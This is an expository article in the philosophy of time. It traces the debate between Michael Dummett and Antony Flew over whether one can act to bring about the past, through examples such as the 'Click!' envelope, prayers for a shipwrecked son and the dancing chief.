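# Dummett and Flew on Acting to Bring About the Past

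## The 1954 symposium: Dummett's case and Flew's reply

Backward causation is causation in which the cause comes later than its effect. Ordinarily, causes come before their effects, or at least no later, as an infection comes before a fever. Philosophers ask whether this order is part of the meaning of "cause" or only a very general fact about the world, to which there could be exceptions. Backward causation is closely related to time travel but distinct from it. Time travel involves a causal loop, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) points out, but backward causation need not.

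The modern debate began in July 1954, when Michael Dummett and his former tutor Antony Flew took opposite sides at Oxford. Dummett returned to the subject in *Bringing About the Past* (1964), arguing that in unusual circumstances it could be reasonable to act so that something should already have happened. Philosophers have since linked his examples to Newcomb's problem, in which someone chooses between boxes that a reliable predictor has already filled.

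Dummett and Flew took part in a symposium at the 1954 Joint Session, the yearly meeting of two British philosophical bodies, the Aristotelian Society and the Mind Association. The session ran from 9 to 11 July, and its symposia appear in the Aristotelian Society's *Belief and will* (1954). Such a symposium pairs two papers on a set question, here "Can an Effect Precede Its Cause?" Dummett wrote the first paper and Flew replied, each in eighteen pages.

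Dummett had just turned twenty-nine. He had come to Christ Church, Oxford, after four years in the army, and Isaacson and Rumfitt (2018), in *Michael Anthony Eardley Dummett*, name Flew among his philosophy tutors there. In 1950 he took a First and won a fellowship at All Souls College. Time was one of his early preoccupations. His papers from this period are short and terse, and Isaacson and Rumfitt warn that the reader must supply some vital steps. Flew was two years older and later became best known for his writing on religion, but he kept returning to this dispute. Spellman (1982), in *Causing Yesterday's Effects*, lists further contributions by him in 1956, 1957 and 1973.

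### Why the question seemed closed

David Hume's 1748 definition of a cause seemed to rule out causes that come after their effects. "We may define a cause to be an object followed by another," he wrote, adding that objects similar to the second follow all objects similar to the first. Readers have always taken "followed" in the temporal sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On that reading, a cause later than its effect is a contradiction in terms. Immanuel Kant reached much the same conclusion for a different reason, since he counted the priority of causes among the truths about the world that we know without consulting experience. No known phenomenon seemed to require backward causation either.

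Hume's definition has two parts, a regularity and an order in time, and Dummett's paper begins by separating them. A hostile blog post, *Causality* (2011), quotes the opening. On the ordinary Humean view, Dummett wrote, "a cause is simply a sufficient condition". A is sufficient for B if B occurs whenever A does. But we can also observe that a later event is sufficient for an earlier one, so Dummett asks why the definition should require the cause to come first.

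The blog answers that this is just how we talk. It adds that being an even prime and being twice one always go together, yet nobody calls either the cause of the other. The example shows that always going together is not enough for causation, but it doesn't show that the missing condition is order in time, because numbers have no order in time.

Backward causation is also consistent with the common-sense objection that nobody can undo what has happened. It would require only that a later act affect the past, by helping to make it what it was. Changing the past would mean turning it into something it was not, which is impossible for the past and the future alike. A woman who stays dry by taking an umbrella, for example, has not replaced a future in which she gets wet with a dry one. There was only ever one future, and her umbrella helped to make it what it was going to be. According to the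 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of backward causation rely on this distinction between affecting and changing the past.

In 1964 Dummett discussed prayers about events already over. Someone who prays for a good outcome without knowing what happened can be asking God to have acted at the time, rather than to undo anything now.

### Processes and quasi-causes

Strictly speaking, Dummett answered no to the symposium's question. His reasons, which Price and Liu (2018) quote at length in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, come from a picture of causal explanation on which a cause starts a process. Once we have explained what started the process, we need no further explanation of why it continues.

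In Dummett's summary, causes "are simultaneous with their immediate effects, but precede their remote effects". For example, a fuse catches at the moment a match touches it, then burns along its length without further help, and the powder explodes at the moment the fire reaches it. The match is the immediate cause of the fuse's catching and the remote cause of the explosion, and it precedes the explosion only because the fuse takes time to burn.

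One event can cause another in only two ways. An immediate cause is simultaneous with its effect, and a remote cause starts a process that later leads to the effect. A later event can do neither, so the rule that no event can cause an earlier one has no exceptions. Dummett considered whether we might allow a few, for phenomena that apparently only later events could explain, and replied that clearly we cannot.

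Hume would have objected to the simultaneous links. In the passage of his *Treatise* that *Hume on the Temporal Priority of Cause over Effect* discusses, he argued that if a cause were simultaneous with its effect, and that effect with its own effect, and so on, there would be no succession and time would vanish. This argument works against a chain made only of instantaneous links, but Dummett's chains have processes between the links, and these take time. The direction of causation then depends entirely on the idea that we explain a process by how it began and not by how it ended. Price and Liu observe that Dummett did not ask whether this idea is a mere convention, like Hume's decision to call the earlier of two regularly joined events the cause.

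He did take up a similar question in 1964, when he imagined a world like ours running in reverse. A sapling shrinks to a pip, an apple forms around the pip out of the soil, and the apple rolls along the ground with growing speed, leaps into the air and attaches itself to a bough. Observers who could not intervene (Dummett imagines "intelligent trees") could not explain from the conditions beforehand why the apple started to roll at that moment or in that direction. Even if they could follow every molecule, they would find only a huge run of coincidences. They would do better to explain events by what came afterwards. Dummett concluded that the usual direction of causes has a basis in the way things happen, but that a world could have lacked it. This view is much more permissive than the flat refusal of 1954.

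Dummett still allowed in 1954 that, if we observed one kind of event to be a sufficient condition for the previous occurrence of another kind, we might explain the earlier event by pointing to the later one. He called such an explanation "quasi-causal". The later event, or quasi-cause, explains the earlier one without counting as its cause. On Price and Liu's reading, no process leads from a quasi-cause to the event it explains. Machula (2008), in *K otázce možnosti zpětné kauzality*, calls the theory a moderate form of backward causation and rejects the arguments for it.

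Dummett had an imaginary objector draw out the concession's consequence for action. The objector argues that if a later event could explain an earlier one, it might be reasonable to produce the later event in order that the earlier one should have occurred. Since that is plainly nonsense, the objector concludes, the explanation is nonsense too. Seddon (1991), in *Precognition and Backwards Causation*, mistakenly quotes this passage as Dummett's own opinion, when Dummett stated the objection in order to answer it. He accepted that such explanations might make the action reasonable but denied that this was nonsense, so he needed only one case in which such an action would make sense.

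### The envelope and the word "Click!"

At the end of the paper, Dummett imagines finding that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope turns out not to contain a bill. He keeps up the practice for several months, investigates, and finds no ordinary reason for the absence of bills. He claims that it would then not be irrational to say "Click!" in order that the letter should not be a bill, and that the habit would be superstitious only in the sense in which belief in causal laws is superstitious.

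The obvious objection is that the envelope either already contains a bill or does not, so saying "Click!" is "redundant or fruitless". Dummett first clarifies that he supposes the word prevents anyone from having sent him a bill the day before, not that it turns a bill into a letter from a friend. Preventing the bill from having been sent would affect the past without changing it.

He then grants that if the man says "Click!", it follows that he would have found no bill had he looked at the letter beforehand. But it does not follow that a bill is equally likely whether he says the word or keeps quiet. If the regularity is genuine, the chances differ, and his saying "Click!" is good evidence that there is no bill.

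Dummett could settle the matter in seconds by opening the envelope, so why gather evidence about it? He answers that this evidence is "not merely collected but brought about". A man who reads a barometer collects evidence about the weather, whereas Dummett produces his evidence at will. The difference matters only if the evidence is as good when he produces it as when he merely comes across it, and often that is not so. If a man pushes the needle of his barometer round to "Fair", its position is no longer evidence about the weather. The example therefore depends on the regularity continuing to hold when Dummett says the word on purpose because he dreads a bill. He builds this into the story, in which he has been saying the word on purpose for months.

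If he says "Click!" over every envelope, he can compare the results only with the months before he started, and any change may have another cause, such as his creditors losing his address. Seddon discusses a variant from John Beloff that avoids this problem. In it, a man always finds a cheque in the post when he claps his hands before opening it, and never finds one when he forgets to clap.

Seddon is still not persuaded. He argues that nothing a person does today can make it more likely that something happened yesterday. This is right in one sense of "likely", because what happened yesterday is already settled. But Dummett's chances concern what a man who has not yet looked should expect, and that does depend on whether he says the word. Seddon cannot assume that this change in expectation gives the man no reason to act, because that is the point in dispute.

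Seddon also asks which clap goes with which cheque. In forward causation a traceable process joins each cause to its own effect, and he finds a process running backwards inconceivable. The matching problem seems less serious for "Click!", because Dummett says the word over one particular envelope (given two, he could say it over one and open the other in silence). Dummett had already accepted that there is no such backward process, which is why he wrote "quasi".

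### Flew's reply

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Flew held that the idea of an effect before its cause involved contradictions in terms. Garrett (2022), in *Max Black and Backwards Causation*, traces philosophers' use of the word "bilk" to page 57 of Flew's paper. To bilk a supposed backward cause is to let its effect happen and then prevent the cause. Max Black made this manoeuvre famous in 1956.

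The charge of contradiction does not count against Dummett if the contradiction is meant to lie in the phrase "later cause", which he had already given up, or in the notion of altering what has happened, which he was not proposing to do. He proposed that it could be sensible to do something in order that something else should have happened, and no definition of "cause" rules that out. In 1986, in remarks that Price and Liu quote, he was still complaining that a man who asks "Is there any sense in doing this thing?" has been cheated if he gets a lecture on the use of the word "cause".

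There is also a tension in Flew's own position. One of Hume's greatest achievements, according to Flew's *Another Idea of Necessary Connection*, was the principle that, before experience, anything may appear able to produce anything. For all we know in advance, a falling pebble might put out the sun. Garrett uses the same principle to defend backward causation, arguing that if no causal connection is excluded in advance, one running from today to yesterday is not excluded either. Flew could answer that Hume's principle concerns only which things might be causes, and that the definition of a cause fixes the order of cause and effect. That answer is consistent, but it makes his case depend entirely on the definition.

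He offered a more specific diagnosis thirty years after the symposium. Flew (1984), in a review of *Consciousness and Causality*, a debate between D. M. Armstrong and Norman Malcolm, remarked in passing that Dummett had been misled into answering yes. The mistake, he thought, was a failure to separate causal readings of "necessary condition" and "sufficient condition" from readings in terms of material implication. (The "yes" is not quite accurate for 1954. It fits the paper of 1964 better, where Dummett wrote of "backwards causality" and dropped the "quasi".)

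### Does "Click!" need more than a correlation?

Material implication is the weakest sense that logicians give to "if". To say that *p* materially implies *q* is only to deny that *p* is true while *q* is false, so *p* and *q* need not be connected. For example, "If Dummett says 'Click!' over this envelope, it contains no bill" is true in this sense of every envelope he opens in silence, because the first half is false. It is also true of every letter from a friend, whatever he says over it, because the second half is true.

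A general statement that B occurs whenever A occurs is stronger, since it covers every case of A, but it still does not imply that B depends on A. Whenever a felled oak has a hundred rings, it has stood for about a hundred years. The rings are therefore a sufficient condition of the earlier growth, but carving more of them would not make a tree older. Every trace and record is a similar example. If Dummett had inferred advice about action directly from this kind of sufficiency, Flew's criticism would be decisive.

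The texts give Flew some support. Spellman points out that in 1964 Dummett used material implication to express what it is for an act to be effective, and concludes that in both papers Dummett took causal relations to be regularities.

Still, the "Click!" example contains more than a regularity. Dummett required strong grounds for believing in it and "no alternative (causal) explanation". *Backwards Causation and Max Black's Abominable Conjunction* later spelled out what such a condition must exclude. Besides the correlation itself, it lists the absence of any other apparent explanation, of an apparent common cause, and of evidence that the earlier event is secretly producing the later one. Dummett's example could fail on any of these counts. He might feel like saying "Click!" only in months when he has paid what he owes. Or he might half notice the typed address of a bill and, without realising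 it, hold his tongue. In either case the correlation would be perfect, but saying "Click!" would have no effect on the post, and Dummett's own condition would rule the case out.

Garrett's conditions are stricter, since he adds that nothing earlier or simultaneous caused the supposed effect. "Click!" could hardly meet this condition, because each friend's letter has an ordinary cause in the friend's decision to write it. But the match over several months between the word and the contents of the envelopes has no ordinary explanation. Dummett's wording suggests that he had this match in mind, because he looks for a reason why no bills came during the whole period and cannot find one. Even so, if the friend's decision fully accounts for today's letter, it is not clear what the word contributed to it.

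The tree rings also differ from the envelopes in that carving rings breaks the link between rings and age, while saying "Click!" deliberately does not, by hypothesis, break the link with bills. Dummett held in 1964 that we could acquire causal beliefs only by starting from cases in which the cause is a voluntary action of our own. If so, a regularity that a person can exploit at will has passed the sort of test by which people tell causes from mere signs. A material implication can hold without passing this test, but "Click!" passes it, so Flew's verdict looks mistaken as an account of what went wrong in this example.

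A defender of Flew might say that causal sufficiency needs a counterfactual too. Hume himself added that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Here that means asking whether there would have been a bill had Dummett kept silent. The standard method, which goes back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, is to keep history as it was up to the moment of speaking and replace the word with silence. The letter is already in his hand, so it stays as it was, and the answer is no. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a method that holds the past fixed will give that answer in every case of supposed backward causation, so it is not independent evidence against this one. Dummett had said in 1954 that our normal ways of judging such conditionals "break down" for regularities that run counter to the ordinary causal ones. That protects him from the objection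 but leaves him without an agreed counterfactual of his own.

Flew's distinction would be more convincing if someone could say what a causal condition has that a well-tested regularity lacks. Roderick Chisholm and Richard Taylor faced this difficulty in 1960, in a passage that Spellman quotes. They saw some truth in the claim that future events are sometimes up to us. But if it is true, they wrote, then "up to us" must convey an idea that no analysis into necessary and sufficient conditions can capture, and it is "exceedingly difficult to see what that idea might be".

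## Whether acting for a past result is pointless

In 1964 Dummett thought backward causation least troublesome for creatures who cannot act, such as the intelligent trees of his reversed world. He added that people were once in the same position as the trees when they observed the heavens. Before Newton, most people assumed that the stars and planets had their own laws. They might have been right, and those laws might have run from later events to earlier ones. In *The practical arrow*, Price describes the trees' notion of cause as a thin one, tied to explanation, whereas the full notion also requires experience of acting.

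The difficulty begins with action. In 1954 Dummett imagined an objector who called it nonsense to do one thing in order that another should already have happened, and he spends the rest of the 1964 paper looking for a reason why it would be nonsense.

### The father's prayer

A man hears on the radio that a ship went down in the Atlantic two hours ago and that there were a few survivors. His son was on board, and he at once prays that his son should not have drowned. Dummett chose this case because he knew of no other in which ordinary people naturally try to affect the past. He had heard that orthodox Jewish theologians considered such a prayer blasphemous because God cannot do what is logically impossible, so asking him to alter the past mocks him.

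Dummett compares prayer about the past with a father's prayer, before the ship sails, for his son's safe crossing. The father is asking only that his son not drown. He is not asking that, if his son is going to drown, God should make him not be going to drown. English obscures this a little because the future tense sometimes expresses present plans, as when a newspaper announces that a marriage "will not now take place". Dummett sets that use aside and takes the future to be whatever actually happens later.

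The prayer after the wreck can be read the same way, as the father asking God to have saved his son at the time. But if he had heard a list of survivors on the radio that didn't include his son, and had ruled out a mistake, he would be asking for the impossible.

A believer can also explain how the late prayer might work. An early prayer makes sense because God will remember it when the time comes. But God also knows the future, so at the moment of the wreck he knew the father would pray, and may have acted on that knowledge. Timpe (2005), in *Prayers for the past*, argues that such prayers can be effective on three of the four accounts of God's knowledge he examines. The exception is openism, on which God does not know in advance what people will freely choose.

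Moria (2025), in *Why is praying for the past wrong?*, accepts the explanation but points out an odd consequence. If God took a supporter's prayer into account before the match, it makes no difference whether the supporter knows the score when he prays, so he could pray for a win he has already read about. Timpe accepts this, but Moria finds it highly implausible and argues that prayers about the past are an unfitting response even when they are effective. This criticism does not refute Dummett's point, because it allows that such prayers can work.

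The explanation does rely heavily on foreknowledge, since what God knows at the time of the wreck already depends on what the father does two hours later. Dummett concluded from this that if acting for a past result is always absurd, so is foreknowledge. He did not think it obvious that only God could have foreknowledge. Bertrand Russell and A. J. Ayer held that it would be memory in reverse, which people happen to lack. If someone did have it, I could sensibly do something in order for that person to have known I would do it and acted accordingly.

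### The same argument about an air raid

Someone might tell the father that his prayer is pointless whatever happened to his son. Dummett noticed that this argument has the same form as one that was very popular in London during the bombing. The table compares the two arguments, with the prayer version expanded to match the London one.

| Step | The prayer | The air raid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either your son has drowned or he has survived. | Either you will die in this raid or you will survive. |
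| 2 | If he has drowned, he has drowned even if you pray. | If you will die, you will die even if you take precautions. |
| 3 | So if he has drowned, your prayer is useless. | So if you will die, precautions are useless. |
| 4 | If he has survived, he has survived even if you do not pray. | If you will survive, you will survive even if you take no precautions. |
| 5 | So if he has survived, your prayer is superfluous. | So if you will survive, precautions are superfluous. |
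| 6 | Either way, praying is pointless. | Either way, taking precautions is pointless. |

Some Londoners applied the reasoning to single bombs, saying that a bomb either had your number on it or did not. Bledin, in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*, traces this reasoning to the "Idle Argument" in Cicero's *De Fato* of 44 BCE.

Dummett assumes that nobody wants to accept the air-raid argument. So anyone who accepts the prayer argument has to find a fault in the air-raid argument that the prayer argument does not share. Replying that the son has already drowned or been saved, while the raid is still to come, only repeats that one argument concerns the past and the other the future.

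The two arguments might differ at step 1. Some philosophers, including Aristotle on one reading, have denied that statements about undecided future events are true or false yet. If the air-raid argument failed for that reason, the father could not use the same reply, because his son's fate is already a fact. Dummett answers that these philosophers usually accept that such a statement becomes true or false when the time comes. The fatalist can then begin again with "Either the statement that you will die is going to become true, or it is going to become false". Blocking this version too would require denying that we can talk about what will actually happen, as opposed to how things are tending now. Dummett acknowledges that, for lack of space, he assumes this denial is unacceptable.

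Ordinary judgments support his view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* gives the example of someone who said in 1972 that the horse Red Rum would win the Grand National the next year. We would naturally say that he was right in 1972, without supposing that the win was already inevitable.

### Two readings of "if"

Dummett accepts step 3 but objects to the move from step 4 to step 5. There the fatalist relies on a respectable principle, that an act does not bring about what would have happened without it. (Dummett remarks that Thomas Aquinas used a similar principle when he held that ignorance excuses a wrong only if the person would not have done it had he known better.) But perhaps I am going to survive precisely because I am going to take shelter.

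Everything turns on "if". To get from "you will survive" to "you will survive even if you take no precautions", the fatalist needs a weak reading, on which "if A, B" is true whenever B is true. Material implication, the reading that Flew accused Dummett of confusing with a causal one, is weak in this way, since it makes "if A, B" false only when A is true and B is false. That gives four possibilities:

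| You take precautions | You survive | "If you take no precautions, you will survive" | "If you take no precautions, you will die" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | true | true |
| yes | no | true | true |
| no | yes | true | false |
| no | no | false | true |

The last two columns are both true in the first two rows, where you take precautions and the "if" clause is therefore false, even though they look like contradictories. Dummett then defines precautions as capable of being effective if it is true both that you will survive if you take them and that you will die if you don't. The first row meets both conditions. In that row it is also true that you will survive if you take no precautions, which is all the fatalist has established. So he cannot conclude that the precautions are ineffective.

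The fatalist could insist on a stronger sense of "if", in which the two conditionals exclude each other. Step 5 would then follow from step 4. But step 4 would no longer follow from the fact that you will survive alone, since you may survive only because you take shelter. Dummett preferred to argue from the weak sense because he thought the strong one "notoriously difficult to elucidate".

The truth table does not depend on tense. If the son survived, then in the weak sense he survived even if his father does not pray, and it may be equally true that if his father does not pray, the son drowned. Dummett then gives the same answer in the case of a tribal chief who dances to bring about past bravery. In *Michael Dummett, Reasons to Act, and Bringing About the Past*, Garrett (2020) accepts this answer but not Dummett's reply to a second argument.

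### Is that enough to make an act effective?

The pair of weak conditionals is much too broad a definition of effectiveness. Suppose a man in a remote village that no bomber will ever reach goes down to his cellar every night and survives the war. He belongs in the first row of the table, so both of Dummett's conditionals are true of him, although the cellar didn't protect him from anything. Or suppose a woman stays at the supper table and dies when a huge bomb destroys her house and the shelter beside it. She belongs in the last row. It is true in the weak sense that she will survive if she takes shelter, because she doesn't take it, and it is true that she will die if she stays. The definition therefore counts the shelter as capable of saving her, although she would have died in it.

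The answer to the fatalist holds despite this objection. The fatalist must claim that precautions cannot be effective when "if you take no precautions, you will survive" is true. One person whom a shelter saved is enough to refute that claim. On any account of what saving someone involves, that person survived, so the conditional is true of them in the weak sense.

Besides a refutation, the father needs a reason to pray, and conditionals that merely happen to be true do not give him one. Dummett's chief claims to have good empirical grounds for believing both conditionals before he has decided what to do. The villager has no such grounds, because until he decides to go down to the cellar, he has no reason to think that he will die if he stays upstairs. Frank Ramsey made a related point in 1929, in a passage that Price quotes. When we deliberate, Ramsey wrote, "If I do p, q will result" can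 count as a material implication, but an unusual one, because we are not trying to discover whether p is true. We can make it true or false. On this view, we can use the weak "if" in deliberation, provided that the evidence for the conditional holds whichever way we choose.

Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, thought that Dummett was roughly right about the fatalist but that he could not explain why the argument persuades anyone. Stalnaker did not believe that people shift between two senses of "if". Suppose I had learned that I would survive and had not yet decided whether to take shelter. I could reasonably conclude that I needn't bother, and likewise if I had learned that I would die. Each half of the argument is good reasoning for someone who has the information it assumes. On Stalnaker's account, the mistake comes only at step 6, which applies the conclusion to someone who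 has neither piece of information.

Bledin also puts the fault at the end, and backs this up with numbers. A large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb are equally likely, and shelter saves you only from the small one. Life is worth 100, death −100, and the trouble of going to the shelter costs 1. Given that you will die, staying at supper is better by one point, and given that you will survive, it is again better by one point. But sheltering raises your chance of survival from one third to two thirds, so its expected value works out at about 32, against about −33 for staying. The fatalist's advice is right on each supposition and badly wrong for someone who does not know which holds. (The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem also goes case by case.)

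This seems to me the better diagnosis. Reasoning by cases is a good guide to action when the act makes no difference to how likely each case is. If the son is just as likely to have survived whether or not his father prays, the prayer is pointless as a way of saving him. Anyone who defends the prayer version of the argument must therefore claim that past outcomes, unlike future ones, never depend on what we do now.

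### The fixity of the past

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that almost everyone denies that we can alter the past, while a smaller majority denies that we can affect it. Only the second denial would make the prayer pointless, and it does not follow from the first.

Ramsey tried to say what "settled" could mean beyond "past". He proposed that my own present choice is irrelevant, for me, to anything in the past, even though other people may read it as a sign of what happened. He did not mean that present events tell us nothing about past ones, which he called plainly untrue. Price illustrates the proposal with a taste for a certain doughnut that people acquire by growing up in Berlin. An onlooker who sees a woman choose one may take it as a sign that she is a Berliner. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up there, even if she has forgotten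 where she grew up, because choosing it for that reason would break the usual link between choosing the doughnut and growing up in Berlin. We deliberate before we act, so our deliberation interferes with the connections between our acts and earlier events.

This is a real difference between past and future that Dummett's comparison of the two arguments does not show. The difference explains why acting for a past result is nearly always silly, but it does not apply to the father's case. If God foresees prayers, he also foresees deliberate ones, so a father who prays so that his son will have survived does not break the connection. Price himself limits the conclusion to normal circumstances.

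John Martin Fischer's stricter principle, as *Fischer and Fate* states it, is that a person cannot do something if, had they done it, some fact about the past would not have been a fact. Suppose the son survived only because God foresaw the father's prayer. Had the father kept silent, the son would have drowned, so by this principle the father cannot keep silent. Likewise, if the son drowned but his father's prayer would have saved him, the father cannot pray. Mackie (2022), in *Ability, Relevant Possibilities, and the Fixity of the Past*, argues that even this principle fails to capture the intuitive idea of a fixed past, and replaces it with a stronger one about abilities.

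On Fischer's principle, the son may still owe his life to the father's prayer, but the father could not have refrained from praying. That is a surprising claim about what fathers are able to do, and the truism that nobody can change what has happened does not support it. If it were true, fathers of drowned sons should sometimes find, before any news had reached them, that they could not pray.

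## The dancing chief and the attempt to refute him by experiment

Dummett's main example of 1964 is a tribal chief who dances. Unlike the case of the fathers of shipwrecked sons, it recurs regularly enough to test. Every second year the tribe sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their manhood. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and spend two days returning. Observers go with them and tell the chief on their return whether they were brave. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave, although the hunt ends on the fourth.

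The chief dances because the tribe has mistaken beliefs about causes, not to please the gods. The tribe also relies on his ceremonies for its weather and crops. A visitor might think it silly to suppose that a dance can affect men two days' journey away, but the last two days of dancing seem to involve a much worse mistake. If that mistake is a logical one, we should be able to show it to the chief without disturbing his other beliefs, whatever the facts turn out to be. Dummett therefore supposes that the facts favour the chief as much as they can.

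For several years an earlier chief danced for only the first four days, with disastrous results. The present chief twice fell ill after four days of dancing, and both times the young men behaved badly. With one hunt every two years, this can't be a long record, but we can imagine a longer one. The chief agrees that he would not dance once the party was home, but only because he would then know how the men had behaved. When we tell him that they have already been brave or cowardly, whatever he does now, he answers us as Dummett answered the fatalist, so we are left with trying to refute him by experiment.

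### Black's penny

Max Black had described an experiment of this sort in "Why Cannot an Effect Precede Its Cause?" (1956), in a passage that Garrett quotes at length. Houdini announces "heads" or "tails", someone tosses a penny a minute later, and Houdini is always right. If we have good evidence that his announcements do not influence the tosses and that the match between them has no other ordinary explanation, should we say that the toss causes the announcement?

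Black thought that the later toss could not cause Houdini's announcement. Once Houdini has spoken, we can decide not to toss the penny, and then there is no toss to have caused what he said. Black found it hard, if not impossible, to square our use of causal words with the idea that later tosses cause some of these announcements and not others. He preferred another argument, in which we learn to make the penny fall as we please, wait for Houdini to speak, and then try to make it fall the other way. If we succeed, Houdini is not always right. If we can't, his announcement must be influencing the toss in some strange way. Black said this would be extraordinary, but it would be causation in the usual direction.

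Flew continued his criticism in the same journal, *Analysis*, in "Effects before their causes?" (1956) and "Causal disorder again" (1957). Roache (2009), in *Bilking the bilking argument*, attributes to both Flew and Black the argument that if you manage to bilk the later event, it did not cause the earlier one, and if you fail every time, you have grounds for thinking that the earlier event is causing your failures.

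Stopping a toss after Houdini's announcement shows only that this toss did not cause that announcement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, other tosses may still have caused other announcements. Garrett compares the case to a light that one switch normally keeps on and a back-up switch keeps on whenever the first is off. Perhaps the toss causes Houdini's announcement when there is a toss, and preventing the toss causes it when there is not. Garrett admits that the laws of such a world would be "wildly disjunctive", since whatever prevented the toss, whether the tosser's forgetfulness, the tosser's death or a bolt of lightning, would have to cause the same earlier announcement.

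That is enough to show that Black had not found a contradiction, but it is little help to anyone who wants to use the connection. A gambler who has bet that Houdini said "heads" and hopes to win by tossing heads needs the match to hold when someone tosses the penny for a purpose.

### The challenge to the chief

Black lets the effect happen and then removes the cause, whereas Dummett supplies the cause when the effect seems to be missing. We tell the chief that his knowledge cannot alter what his dancing does, so if a dance can make the young men have been brave, it should work even after he has learned that they were cowards. But then it would be changing the past, which is absurd. We conclude that since the dance cannot work after he knows, it cannot work before he knows either.

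The chief could reply that the dance causes bravery only when the chief who performs it doesn't know the outcome. Dummett sees no way to argue him out of this without attacking his whole system of beliefs. He still rules the reply out, because a chief with causal beliefs so unlike ours would have nothing to teach us about our own case. Dummett therefore has the chief agree that the dance itself causes bravery, and we ask him to dance after the observers have reported cowardice.

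We could not set a believer in air-raid shelters the corresponding test of taking shelter on a night when he is going to die. Dummett holds that we know about the future either by predicting it from causal laws or by intending something. If the man can predict from causal laws that he will die whatever he does, he can't also think that sheltering will save him. If he knows it from his own intention to die, he gives up that intention as soon as he agrees to save himself. With past events we seem to have another source of knowledge, the report of someone who was there.

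Dummett does not say what the chief did on the fifth and sixth days of a hunt that ends in a bad report. If he danced through them as usual, the report counts against the dance before the test begins. The test is cleaner if he waits until the observers are back to do the last part of the dance.

### What the results would show

If the chief dances and the report that they were not brave still stands, then his dancing was not sufficient for their bravery. He can still have a motive for dancing, because that requires only a significant positive correlation, and he can count this hunt as one of the times when the dance did not work. But a long series of such results would destroy the correlation.

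Suppose instead that the chief tries to dance and his limbs unaccountably don't respond. Dummett thinks we may then say that the young men's bravery makes the dance possible, not the other way round. The chief should stop saying that he dances in order that they should have been brave. At most, he can try to dance to find out whether they were. Black gave the same answer about the penny that won't fall as we please.

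An ordinary accident is harder to interpret. For example, a neighbouring tribe may march to attack, forcing the chief to call off the dance, or a snake may bite him. Each event has a natural explanation that has nothing to do with lions. The chief can call such accidents bad luck if they happen now and then. But Dummett says that if they happen much more often after reports of cowardice than in a control group of dances (when the chief knows that the men were brave, or doesn't know how they behaved), their frequency needs explaining, even though each accident already has an explanation.

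Philosophers of physics have argued about the same pattern in time machines. Ismael (2003), in *Closed Causal Loops and the Bilking Argument*, discusses John Earman's imaginary rocket, which fires a probe into its own past unless a safety switch is on. The switch turns on if a sensor detects the probe's arrival. If every part worked, the rocket would fire the probe if and only if it did not fire it, so some part must go wrong on every attempt. Paul Horwich thought it implausible that mishaps would occur so reliably. Ismael replies that anyone who describes the attempts as self-defeating has already selected only failures. Her telephone calls to her mother may fail for many reasons, but if we consider only the failed calls, it is no coincidence that every one of them failed.

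The same holds for the tribe if we imagine a dance that guarantees earlier bravery. Whenever the men had been cowards on a hunt, no dance would follow, each time for a separate, ordinary reason. Ismael grants that adding a button that disables the safety switch produces a striking correlation between the button's position and the malfunctions, but she denies that even this counts against the possibility of time travel. She may be right, but the chief's question is the more practical one of whether he can dance whenever he chooses, and he can no longer think so if accidents mostly stop him after bad news.

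The chief may also dance and later find out that the men were brave after all and that someone had bribed the observers to lie. The hunt is then no exception to the correlation. If this happens fairly often, he will stop thinking it pointless to dance after a bad report. Dummett suggests that the chief may in time treat the dance itself as a reason to disbelieve the observers, even when he has no other evidence against them.

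### How much a bad report leaves for the dance to do

Before the experiments, the chief stopped caring about the dance as soon as the observers had spoken. Dummett explains that the chief may have thought them so likely to be right that dancing would make no significant difference, even if he didn't think them infallible.

An example with made-up numbers shows when this is reasonable. Suppose the men are brave on 90% of hunts with the dance and 30% of hunts without it, and the observers are right 99% of the time either way. In a thousand hunts with the dance, the men are brave on 900, and the observers wrongly report 9 of these as cowardly. The men are cowardly on the other 100, and the observers correctly report 99 of these. So after a report of cowardice, the chance that the men were brave is 9 in 108, or about 8%. In a thousand hunts without the dance, there are 3 false reports of cowardice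 and 693 true ones, so the chance is about 0.4%. The table gives this chance for observers of different accuracy.

| What the chief has heard | With the dance | Without the dance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 90% | 30% |
| Bad report, observers 80% accurate | 69% | 10% |
| Bad report, observers 99% accurate | 8% | 0.4% |
| Bad report, observers 99.9% accurate | 0.9% | 0.04% |

In every row, dancing multiplies the odds of bravery by 21. Before any report, the odds are 9 to 1 if the chief dances and 3 to 7 if he doesn't. The gain in probability can shrink, but a bad report from observers who are right four times in five reduces it only from 60 percentage points to slightly under 60. Suppose that bravery is worth 100 to the chief and the trouble of dancing is a loss of 1. After a bad report from observers who are 99% accurate, he should still dance, since the higher chance of bravery is worth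 about 8 to him. If the observers are 99.9% accurate, it is worth less than 1, so he should not dance. Trusting the observers therefore makes the dance pointless only if they are very accurate.

These figures compare a chief who dances whatever he hears with one who sits still whatever he hears. If he lets the report decide, the figures can't all hold. Suppose that over many hunts he waits for the report, dances after every bad one and, in Black's spirit, rests after every good one. If the men are brave on 90% of the hunts with a dance, nine in ten bad reports must be false. If they are brave on only 30% of the hunts without a dance, seven in ten good reports must be false too. Observers who are right 99% of the time cannot have such a record. Whatever the exact percentages, for dancing to be positively correlated with bravery under this policy, bravery would have to be more common after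 bad reports than after good ones, and the chief would do better to believe the opposite of what he heard.

### Three beliefs that cannot all survive

This is one way of seeing why Dummett concluded that nobody can go on holding all of the following beliefs, however the tests come out:

- the dance is positively correlated with the men's earlier bravery;
- the chief can dance or not, as he chooses;
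- he can find out whether they were brave independently of whether he intends to dance.

The beliefs are incompatible, though not outright contradictory, in the sense that there is always a series of actions that will force the chief to give up at least one. If he keeps dancing after bad reports and the reports turn out to be true, he can no longer believe in the correlation. If something keeps stopping him, he can no longer believe that he has the power to dance. If the reports keep proving false, he can no longer believe that he can weigh them without considering what he is about to do.

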